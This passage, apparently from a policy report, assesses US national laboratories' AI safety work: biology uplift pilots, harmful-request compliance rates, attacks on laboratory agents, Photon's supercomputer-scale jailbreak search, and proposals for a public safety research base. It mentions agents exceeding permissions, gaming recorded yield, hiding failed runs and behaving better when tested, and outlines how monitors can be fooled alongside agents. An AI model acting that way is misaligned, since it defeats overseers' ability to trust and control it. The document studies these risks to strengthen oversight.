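| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Produced proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The group with AI did better on every measure, but the study was far too small to show that AI was the reason. If o1 made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded at the first attempt in either group, dividing the ten participants at random would still put at least three of those four in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap, and the researchers concluded that the task was too easy for the comparison group.

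The researchers' observations of the volunteers may be more useful than the scores. In an earlier version of the study, volunteers using a form of ChatGPT with video and voice repeatedly got instructions to press red buttons on machines that had none. The text-based o1 seemed to fix this, although people complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that developers could add a safeguard by having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common biology equipment. That would hinder some novices with bad intentions but also take away help that honest students need.

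The researchers recommend that future studies concentrate on describing how uplift happens, because people and circumstances vary too much for formal tests of significance. This is only partly convincing, because close observation can show where a safeguard would work, but an official deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much difference it makes. The researchers' proposal for one or more large experiments, possibly run by a consortium, meets this need better. The experiments would find where uplift occurs, and researchers would turn the findings into benchmarks to run on every new model.

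Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) said in July that the study's findings show ways AI can improve novices' skills. The paper that followed in December states only that the results are consistent with such an effect, and a study of ten people can't support a stronger claim. Los Alamos paid for the study from its internal research fund, and OpenAI supplied the model and technical help.

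The pilot is weak evidence about current models because o1 dates from 2024. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, found mixed evidence that AI helps people with physical laboratory work. It also cites a 2026 study of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, in which novices using language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. AI may therefore help beginners much more with design than with bench work, but that limit is less reassuring if a robotic laboratory does the bench work.

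### Science models and dangerous requests

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) compared four models built for science with three general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most of the tests concern truthfulness and whether small changes to a question cause a model to make mistakes. Two others directly concern misuse. One uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The other measures how often a model complies with harmful requests.

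The table gives results for five of the models, prompted without worked examples. One of them is FORGE-L, which Oak Ridge trained on more than 200 million scientific articles.

| Model | Correct answers on hazardous biology | Compliance with harmful chemical and biological requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 87% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 84% | 4% |
| Galactica-120B (science) | 63% | 56% |
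| SciGLM-6B (science) | 48% | 92% |
| FORGE-L (science) | 12% | 70% |

Judging a model requires both columns. FORGE-L complied with most of the harmful requests but knew very little, scoring below the 25 percent expected from guessing. (It reached 27 percent when the prompt included two examples, so the format was probably part of the problem.) o4-mini knew far more and refused every harmful request. A model that knows as much as o4-mini and complies as readily as FORGE-L would be worrying, and further training of a strong model on scientific data could produce one by accident.

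The compliance figures are rough because they seem to be based on only 28 chemical and biological requests, and a harmful-looking answer may not contain instructions that work. The general models were less safe in other areas, and Claude complied with 41 percent of requests about cybercrime and intrusion. All seven models are old by the standards of late 2026. Still, Oak Ridge published an unflattering result about its own model and released the tests for others to use, which is good practice for a public laboratory.

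Herron and colleagues also asked the models whether research described to them was ethical. The general models were almost always right, while FORGE-L did little better than chance. These questions don't test alignment, because an agent could correctly answer that hiding failed experiments is unethical and still hide its own.

*Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, lists ways to attack or misuse agents that run experiments. For example, an attacker might send malformed commands through an agent to jam a laboratory robot, or give the agent a task that uses up a shared supercomputer's capacity. The paper found almost no tests for attacks of this kind. *EAIRA* (2025), which presents a method for evaluating AI research assistants, had similarly found that safety evaluations for scientific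 uses were scarce.

Chaturvedi and colleagues propose three layers of defence: constant automated red-teaming, controls at the system's boundary, and a separate safety agent that checks messages between the other agents. The safety agent is the most interesting part for alignment, because it might detect an agent exceeding its instructions even without an attack. But the proposal is a design, and the paper doesn't measure how well it works.

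### Attacks at supercomputer scale

Oak Ridge also founded the Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in 2023, in partnership with the Air Force's research laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security, among others. The centre studies how an adversary might fool, poison or break an AI system. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, it examines hardware, data suppliers and human procedures as well as the model. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research* lists the centre's first four subjects as cybersecurity, biometrics, geospatial intelligence and nuclear nonproliferation.

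CAISER's most distinctive tool is Photon, which runs on the Frontier supercomputer and searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. It starts with attacks that researchers have already published. Many copies of Photon then vary those attacks in parallel and share what works, so that all of them move towards the target model's weak points. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery* says Photon can try 60,000 prompts an hour and has kept 1,920 graphics processors busy more than 95 percent of the time.

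Few universities could match that. But the figures measure speed, and the laboratory's article doesn't report which models Photon broke or how often. Photon can also find only the failures that its scoring program recognises. If that program can't tell a working synthesis route from a plausible wrong one, a chemist will still have to read a great many of the results from 60,000 prompts an hour.

In January 2026, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was forming a group of specialists in autonomous experiments as part of an investment in "assured autonomy", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal AI Enters a 'Storming Phase' Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). Scott Godwin, who directs one of the laboratory's computing centres, said the question was how to move fast "without compromising trust". "Assured autonomy" could include work on agents that disobey instructions, but the article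 gives no methods or results.

### Where the work is strong and where it is thin

The next table sorts these projects by main purpose. It includes Mjölnir, the testbed Livermore helped build for AI models in the energy sector.

| Project | Main purpose | Also covers | Active in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA and Anthropic: red-teaming and classifier | Dangerous capabilities | Misuse safeguards | Unclear |
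| Los Alamos and OpenAI: biology pilot | Dangerous capabilities | | Unclear |
| Oak Ridge: SciTrust 2.0 | Scientific reliability | Dangerous capabilities, misuse safeguards | Unclear |
| Sandia and Los Alamos: trust maturity model | Scientific reliability | Security | Unclear |
| Pacific Northwest: assured autonomy | Scientific reliability | Possibly alignment | Yes, in January |
| Oak Ridge: CAISER and Photon | Security | Misuse safeguards | Yes, in March |
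| Argonne: threats to science agents | Security | Misuse safeguards, some alignment | Yes, paper in March |
| Livermore: Mjölnir testbed | Security | Scientific reliability | Yes, from April |

Three of the eight projects are mainly about reliability, three about security and two about dangerous capabilities. None is mainly about alignment. The laboratories publish a great deal and keep some of their work secret, so this sample doesn't prove that nobody there works on alignment. But the gap fits the rest of the programme, since the Department of Energy has organised the laboratories' Genesis work into five teams, for data, infrastructure, models, challenges and partnerships, and has no team for safety.

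The laboratories are strongest at tests that require expertise or facilities few others have. NNSA has staff who can tell whether a model's answer about a warhead is correct. Los Alamos can put a beginner in a real biology laboratory with a safety observer, and Oak Ridge can use one of the world's largest supercomputers to run attacks on a model. TRAINS, the federal testing taskforce, connects some of these specialists with CAISI.

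The laboratories seem to do the least work on interpretability and alignment. Their closest work is probably the advice from the Genesis working meeting on agents, which includes levels of autonomy and checks on whether an agent respected its permissions. Developers can use that advice to contain an agent that misbehaves, but researchers would still have to find out why it misbehaved. A team might train two agents on the same chemistry task, reward one of them only for recorded yield, and then examine the internals of both for signs that this agent had learned to prioritize the recorded yield over the reaction itself. Argonne or Oak Ridge would have the computers for this, and the team could start with a small open-weight model.

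### What carries over from nuclear weapons work

After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, the three weapons laboratories had to find another way to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. Their engineers calculate the minimum performance a part of the weapon needs and the performance they expect from it. The difference is the margin. They then estimate the uncertainty from measurement error, ageing and flaws in their simulations. They can vouch for the part if the margin is comfortably larger than the uncertainty, and otherwise have to fix something or learn more.

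The same comparison would improve tests for dangerous capabilities. Suppose the Department decided not to publish any model that scores above 60 percent on a test of hazardous chemistry, and a new model scores 50 percent, 10 points below the limit. If better prompts could raise the score by 4 points and hostile fine-tuning by another 9, the uncertainty would be 13 points. That is more than the margin, so nobody should vouch for the model yet.

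Some laboratory researchers have begun to apply similar thinking to AI. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), from Sandia, Los Alamos and Virginia Tech, rates an AI system from 1 to 4 on performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. The performance rating depends on how well people know the system's performance, not on how good that performance is. A rating of 3 requires that someone has tested the system on the actual task and estimated at least one relevant uncertainty.

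Steinmetz and colleagues tried the scale on GPT-4 for answering a nonproliferation analyst's questions about nuclear science. It got a 3 for usability, a 1 for transparency and a 2 for everything else, partly because the only public set of nuclear science questions they knew of had just 100 items. An earthquake-detection system got a 3 for performance because its developers could state its detection rate with a margin of error (0.80 ± 0.05), but only a 1 for safety and security. Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings involve judgement, but a developer using them could not present a high benchmark score as proof that a model is ready for an analyst to use.

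Weapons designers also rely on independent barriers. They work to a limit of one chance in a million that an accident, such as a fire or a plane crash, will set off a nuclear explosion. They can't run enough crash tests to confirm that limit, so they build in several safety devices that work in different ways and show that one accident is very unlikely to defeat them all. The controls that the working meeting proposed for agents in robotic laboratories could serve as similar barriers, provided they fail for different reasons. For example, a prompt that fools an agent may well fool its monitor too if both are copies of the same model.

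Nuclear certification also requires the directors of the weapons laboratories to state in writing each year, under their own names, whether the weapons are safe and reliable. The Genesis models team has promised safety benchmarks, but its public plans do not name anyone who would have to sign such a statement about a model.

The analogy between warheads and AI models fails in several ways. Warhead simulations use well-understood physics and data from more than 1,000 past explosions, while no comparable theory predicts how a language model will respond to a prompt that nobody has tried. A warhead's design also changes slowly, but a self-improving science model may differ from the version that testers approved a month earlier. Finally, ageing metal doesn't react to being inspected, whereas a capable agent may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested, and attackers will look for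 wording that the testers missed.

AI models are in one respect much easier to test than weapons, because testers can copy a model and run it as often as they like. Showing with reasonable confidence that a model fails less than once in a million tries takes about three million tries without a failure, which Photon could run in 50 hours at 60,000 prompts an hour. The result would hold only for that version of the model and prompts like those in the test. It would be much weaker evidence about an agent that runs a robotic laboratory for a week, where each trial takes the full week and a mistake may depend on something that happened on the second day.

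## Whether the laboratories could become a public base for safety research

The national laboratories' work on AI safety consists mostly of separate projects, each with its own sponsor and end date. A public base would be more permanent, with staff whose main job is AI safety, computing time reserved for them, regular access to companies' unreleased models, and a duty to publish whatever isn't secret. The laboratories already have much of what this would take. Members of Congress have proposed parts of such a base, but nobody at the Energy Department seems to have done so publicly.

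### What the laboratories would bring

The laboratories' most visible advantage is computing. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, puts two of the new Genesis machines, Lux at Oak Ridge and Equinox at Argonne, at about 10,000 graphics processors each. He calls them modest, which they are by the standards of AI companies, but they would be large for safety research. A researcher studying why an agent hides its failed runs has to record the model's internal activity as it works, and may have to retrain it several times with one thing changed. A university group with 50 processors can do that only with small models.

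The staff are harder to replace than the machines. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory government reviews of powerful models and argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The weapons laboratories already have cleared staff who know the science. Other laboratories routinely handle pathogens, toxic chemicals and radioactive material, so their staff are used to writing down what could go wrong before they start.

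Their legal form helps too. Sixteen of the 17 laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are run by contractors and work mainly for a government sponsor. Under federal procurement rules, an FFRDC is expected to be objective, avoid organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. It should have less reason to keep a company happy than a commercial auditor that the company chooses and pays.

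### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Two months before Trump launched Genesis, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), the most ambitious proposal for the Department. The bill would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program.

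The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same as the general reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Their developers would have to take part in the programme and give the Secretary whatever he needed for it, which could include the code, the training data and the weights. A developer that refused could not deploy its system, and "deploy" includes publishing the weights. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

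The ban on deployment applies only to companies that fail to participate or hand over the materials, and the bill sets no score that a model has to reach. If testers found that a model could help someone build a weapon, they would give the company a formal report and recommend ways to contain the risk, but the company could still release the model immediately. Blocking the release would require another law, which the programme is meant to help prepare. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and update it every year. Staff would also develop options for managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

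The testers would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which is an unusual task in federal policy. These incidents include loss of control and scheming, in which a system deceives the people in charge of it. One definition of loss of control covers a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". That is broad enough to include both the enzyme agent that tried sequences from outside its permitted family and a chatbot that adds a paragraph nobody requested, so testers would have to decide which deviations matter. Still, this is a requirement to test for unwanted behaviour, and none of the main Genesis documents contains one.

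The bill has gaps that matter for a public base for safety research. It never mentions the national laboratories or CAISI, and it authorises no money. It defines adverse incidents but doesn't require anyone to report them. The testing would be classified, and the developer would receive the results while Congress would receive a summary.

The threshold of 10^26 operations might also exclude the Department's own open model, Genesis-Science-1. Arcee AI's Trinity Large was trained on 2,048 processors for 33 days. Even at a generous 5 quadrillion operations a second per processor, the total would have been about 3 × 10^25, less than a third of the threshold. Genesis-Science-1 will be larger, but it could easily stay below 10^26 too. The Secretary could propose a lower threshold, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

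The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no later action. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, arguing that swarms of rogue agents had removed any doubt about the danger. There is no sign that a vote was held. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that wider Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of that month. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

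### Narrower bills and rival agencies

A House bill names the laboratories explicitly but would give them a smaller job. Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, on 27 July. It directs NNSA to set up a programme that tests advanced models for nuclear risks. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the programme would use the national laboratories to test whether a model reveals sensitive nuclear information, gets around its guardrails, deceives people or acts unpredictably when the stakes are high.

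The ATOMIC Act would apply only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. An investment threshold is easier to check than a computing one, but it would exclude a small company with a dangerous specialised model. Covered developers would have to provide secure access and technical information, and Congress would get a first report within a year. The programme would restore much of NNSA's former nuclear testing duty and give the agency firmer access to models.

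The better-known rival bills give the main task to other agencies. The Frontier Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security who could license private organisations to assess companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Gottheimer's own bill, introduced in November, would give the NSA up to 60 days to review models for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying a model. That is stricter than the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, although a company could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The NSA specialises in codes and computer networks, so it would probably need laboratory scientists to judge the chemistry and biology.

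The Future of AI Innovation Act comes closest to joining the laboratories to CAISI. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports that the bill would give CAISI legal authority to develop standards and benchmarks. The bill would also have NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation coordinate new testbeds that use the national laboratories. These would evaluate the "capabilities and limitations" of AI systems, a phrase that could cover safety but doesn't require it.

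### Whether the Federation's argument fits the laboratories

Some changes wouldn't need a bill. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department designate FFRDCs as outside assessors under Executive Order 14409, the June order on voluntary tests of frontier models. The proposal is meant to fix a flaw in that order, which has the NSA director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. An FFRDC would examine the evidence before cleared federal officials made the final decision. The government already approves the security of cloud computing services in a similar way.

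The proposal names four centres: MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a security centre run by MITRE, and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. None belongs to the Energy Department. The reasons for choosing them apply unevenly to the Department's laboratories.

| Reason for using these centres | Does it apply to the Energy Department's laboratories? |
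|---|---|
| Past work on AI and cybersecurity | Yes, at Oak Ridge and Livermore among others |
| Working relationships with the agencies that run the tests | Partly; the laboratories' main sponsor has no task under the order |
| Secure facilities and technical staff | Yes, particularly at the weapons laboratories |
| No reliance on money from the developers | Mostly, but Genesis partners contribute computing, AI services and expertise |

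The four named centres are therefore the more natural choice for cyber tests. The laboratories would have the better claim if the government extended its tests to nuclear, chemical and biological knowledge, because their past work would then count strongly in their favour. Only the consideration in the last row of the table could disqualify the laboratories.

*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, also from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a new FFRDC at the Commerce Department to study how to evaluate, interpret and control models. It gives the existing laboratories little attention, on the ground that Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mainly use AI for scientific discovery. That is a fair description of most of their AI work, but it leaves out the tests that Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and NNSA have already run. Recent FFRDCs also took about 18 months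 to set up, while the laboratories already exist.

### No proposal inside Genesis

No one seems to have publicly proposed a Genesis challenge on AI safety, a share of the Platform's computing for safety research, or a dedicated safety centre within the programme. The nearest precedent is the Department of Energy AI Act of 2024, a U.S. Senate bill that would have combined AI risk evaluation with scientific AI in one programme and authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

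In friendly advice to the Department, the think tank IFP recommends cutting the list of 26 challenges to a handful, arguing that the Manhattan Project had one goal. That weighs against adding a safety challenge, but IFP also recommends choosing work where the government adds something companies can't, such as classified research, and stating results that Congress can check. A safety challenge would meet both criteria quite well. For instance, it might aim for a tenfold reduction, within three years, in how often laboratory agents exceed their permissions on tasks where breaking a rule improves the score. Progress toward that goal would be easier to measure than progress on several of the existing challenges.

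### Promoting AI and judging it

The most serious objection is that the Department would be judging a technology it is also promoting. Gil's job is to double scientific productivity with AI. An official in his chain of command who found an agent unsafe would delay his programme.

The Department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, is a well-known case of this conflict. In 1954 Congress gave it the job of both encouraging civilian nuclear power and licensing the reactors. By the early 1970s many people no longer trusted it to do both. In hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the Commission's own laboratories testified that its leaders had played down doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974, giving licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the laboratories to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

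The split supports taking safety decisions away from a promoter, though people often cite it as a reason to keep the promoter out of safety work altogether. The problem in 1972 was that the experts' doubts had to pass through managers who wanted reactors built. Congress moved the decision to an independent body and left the experts where they were. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still hires Energy Department laboratories for much of its technical research, and Sandia develops the computer code the commission uses to simulate severe reactor accidents.

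Applied to AI, this would mean that laboratory staff run the tests and someone outside Genesis receives the results at the same time as Gil. CAISI could receive the results for companies' models. For the Department's own models, NNSA might be suitable, since its administrator reports to the Energy Secretary and not to Gil, but NNSA also wants AI for weapons work, so it has a smaller version of the same conflict. These arrangements would probably be adequate for a research base. But a body with the power to approve or block releases shouldn't be in the Energy Department at all, which is an argument against building a permanent regulator on the Hawley and Blumenthal programme.

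### The companies as partners

The second conflict, which has no close precedent, is that a laboratory could depend on a company for the model its chemists use every day while its testers examine that company's next release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are among the Department's Genesis partners, and according to IFP, members of the Genesis consortium are expected to contribute computing power, AI tokens (prepaid use of a model), expertise or other support in kind. Even if the company makes no threats, a laboratory director who knows the tokens are due for renewal may prefer a mildly worded report.

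Some contact with companies is unavoidable, because testers need their models and often their engineers' help. NNSA's nuclear classifier came out of such cooperation. Rules could reduce the risk. The Department could forbid anyone who manages a partnership from editing a test report on that partner, and could pay for the testers' computing itself. It could also send each model to a laboratory that doesn't rely on the company that made it, which is feasible with 17 laboratories and several competing companies. These measures would make laboratory testers much more independent than auditors that companies hire, but less independent than the centres on the Federation's list.

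### Secrecy, pay and money

Secrecy would limit what outsiders learn from safety research at the laboratories. Nuclear results would mostly stay classified, and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would classify the rest of its testing too. But the laboratories wouldn't necessarily be less open than the existing system, since the Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency on testing either. Most alignment research doesn't require secrecy, because it can use open-weight models and harmless tasks. A sensible policy would classify dangerous results and publish the methods, except those that would help an attacker.

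Pay makes it harder for the laboratories to recruit, although less so than for a federal agency. According to the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap that applies to nearly all government employees, and senior researchers five times or more. The cap doesn't directly bind the laboratories' contractors, but they still can't match the companies' salaries. The Federation hopes that an FFRDC would attract researchers who want to choose important problems and publish their work, and some industry researchers do take large pay cuts to move to universities. A laboratory would lose this advantage if it made researchers wait a year for a clearance and then classified their papers, which is another reason to keep alignment research open.

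The Federation's paper also warns that concerns over the Energy Department's management of its FFRDCs led to closer oversight, and then to complaints of micromanagement. A safety team that needed approval from headquarters for each experiment would struggle to keep up with models that change every few months.

Lockwood argues that the Department has largely relabelled existing research money as Genesis funding. He believes it took the $293 million for the 2026 call from other offices and made them compete to get it back. Gil denied such reports to Zhang, but even if he is right, a safety programme without new money would have to displace other work, and physicists who have just lost a grant are unlikely to welcome it. Computing time would be easier to give up than salaries, because a new machine has capacity that nobody yet regards as theirs.

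### Whether CAISI already does this

CAISI already tests companies' models by agreement, so a second federal tester could waste money and annoy companies that had to answer the same questions twice. This is a good argument against having the laboratories compete with CAISI, but a weaker one against having them support it. CAISI works under civil service hiring rules and has no large supercomputer. The laboratories could provide staff and computing power while CAISI remained the companies' point of contact.

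The British government has gone further than Washington in building a single institute for safety research. The AI Security Institute, part of its science and technology department, tests models before release and does research on alignment and control. The funding and staff figures below for the two institutes are from 2024 and 2025 and may be out of date.

| | National laboratories | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
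|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff in all fields; no public count for AI safety | Mostly civil servants, under federal pay limits | More than 100 technical staff (2025) |
| Money | No sum reserved for AI safety in the main Genesis awards | Up to $10 million (fiscal year 2024) | About £66 million a year (2025) |
| Computing | Lux and Equinox, about 10,000 processors each, besides older machines | No large supercomputer of its own | Priority access to national machines, including Isambard-AI with about 5,400 processors |
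| Unreleased models | Through single companies or the TRAINS taskforce | Agreements with at least five leading developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Alignment research | Very little in public | A supporting part in the Action Plan's DARPA programme | Its own teams, and a grant programme that began with £15 million |

The laboratories are far ahead on computing and weapons expertise, but behind on nearly everything specific to AI safety. CAISI has the access, and the British institute, though smaller than any one of the big American laboratories, has a budget and staff dedicated to AI safety.

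New York Governor Kathy Hochul has launched a state AI testing centre at Binghamton University with more than 80 scientists and the use of a $500 million computing partnership. But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. Without CAISI's agreements, or a law in their place, the laboratories would have the same problem with closed models. They could still do a great deal with open-weight models and with those the Department builds itself.

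### What 1 or 5 percent of Genesis funding would buy

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. It rests on these assumptions:

- The base is $613.8 million: the $320 million in awards of December 2025 plus the $293.8 million of the March 2026 funding call. The $150 million from the 2025 budget law isn't added, because it paid for some of these awards.
- The Department spends the whole sum in one year, three-quarters on people and one-quarter on computing.
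- An AI researcher costs $400,000 a year, including benefits, support staff and offices. For comparison, the Software Engineering Institute has roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, or $186,000 a head, but most of them aren't AI researchers.
- An hour on one modern graphics processor costs $3, a plausible rental price.

| | 1 percent | 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $6.1 million | $30.7 million |
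| Researchers for one year at $400,000 | 12 | 58 |
| Staff for one year at $186,000 | 25 | 124 |
| Processor-hours at $3 | 511,000 | 2.6 million |
| The same hours on a machine with 10,000 processors | 2 days | 11 days |

Twelve researchers could test Genesis-Science-1 properly before its release, or develop tests for laboratory agents, but would have trouble doing both. Fifty-eight would be a serious group, about half the size of the British institute's technical staff in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists describes a prototype of its proposed laboratory with dozens of researchers and a budget of a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about the same as the 5 percent option. According to Lockwood's list, the Department gave almost exactly that amount, $30 million, to ModCon, its model-building consortium, in December 2025.

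These figures depend most on the assumption that the money covers a single year. Larger Genesis awards run for three years, and spreading the safety money over the same period would reduce the 58 researchers to 19 and the 12 to four. Starting from the $5 billion that the White House announced in July would make every figure about eight times larger, but that sum includes other agencies' commitments, which the Energy Department can't redirect.

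Reserving machine time would provide more computing than buying it. One percent of Lux and Equinox is 200 processors running all year, or 1.75 million processor-hours. That is more than three times the computing in the 1 percent column, and slightly more than Arcee used to train Trinity's base model, although the processors differ. The Department could reserve this time without a new appropriation, and doing so would barely slow other research.

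### The minimum changes

A working base would need fewer changes than the bills suggest, and the Department could make most of them itself.

| Change | Who could make it | Does it need Congress? |
|---|---|---|
| A Genesis challenge on testing and controlling AI agents | Wright and Kratsios, in the yearly update of the list | No |
| At least 1 percent of Lux and Equinox for safety research, open to outside scientists | Energy Department | No |
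| A testing group that sends its results outside the Genesis leadership | Wright | No, but only a law would protect it from a later secretary |
| Rules that separate testers from company partnerships | Energy Department, through its laboratory contracts | No |
| An agreement between NNSA, the Office of Science and CAISI to share tests and results | Wright and Commerce Secretary Lutnick | No |
| Publication of methods and unclassified results by default | Energy Department | No, within the limits of secrecy law |
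| A budget that lasts several years | Congress | Yes |
| Guaranteed access to companies' unreleased models | Congress | Yes; until then, access depends on voluntary agreements |

The power to stop a release isn't in the table, because a regulator needs it and a research base doesn't.

The two items for Congress have better prospects than they did a year ago. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes, which looks achievable for a modest testing bill with Republican sponsors. But Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives,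 so even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain for this reason (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin suggests another route, which is to attach AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. This suits the laboratories unusually well because they already depend on such bills. Congress authorises NNSA's programmes in the yearly defence bill, so it could add the ATOMIC Act's nuclear testing provisions to the next one, and a president who opposed them would have to veto the whole bill to block them. The energy and water spending bill funds the civilian laboratories. A $30 million line for AI safety there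 would be small enough to survive, but its size would also make it easy for a later committee to cut.
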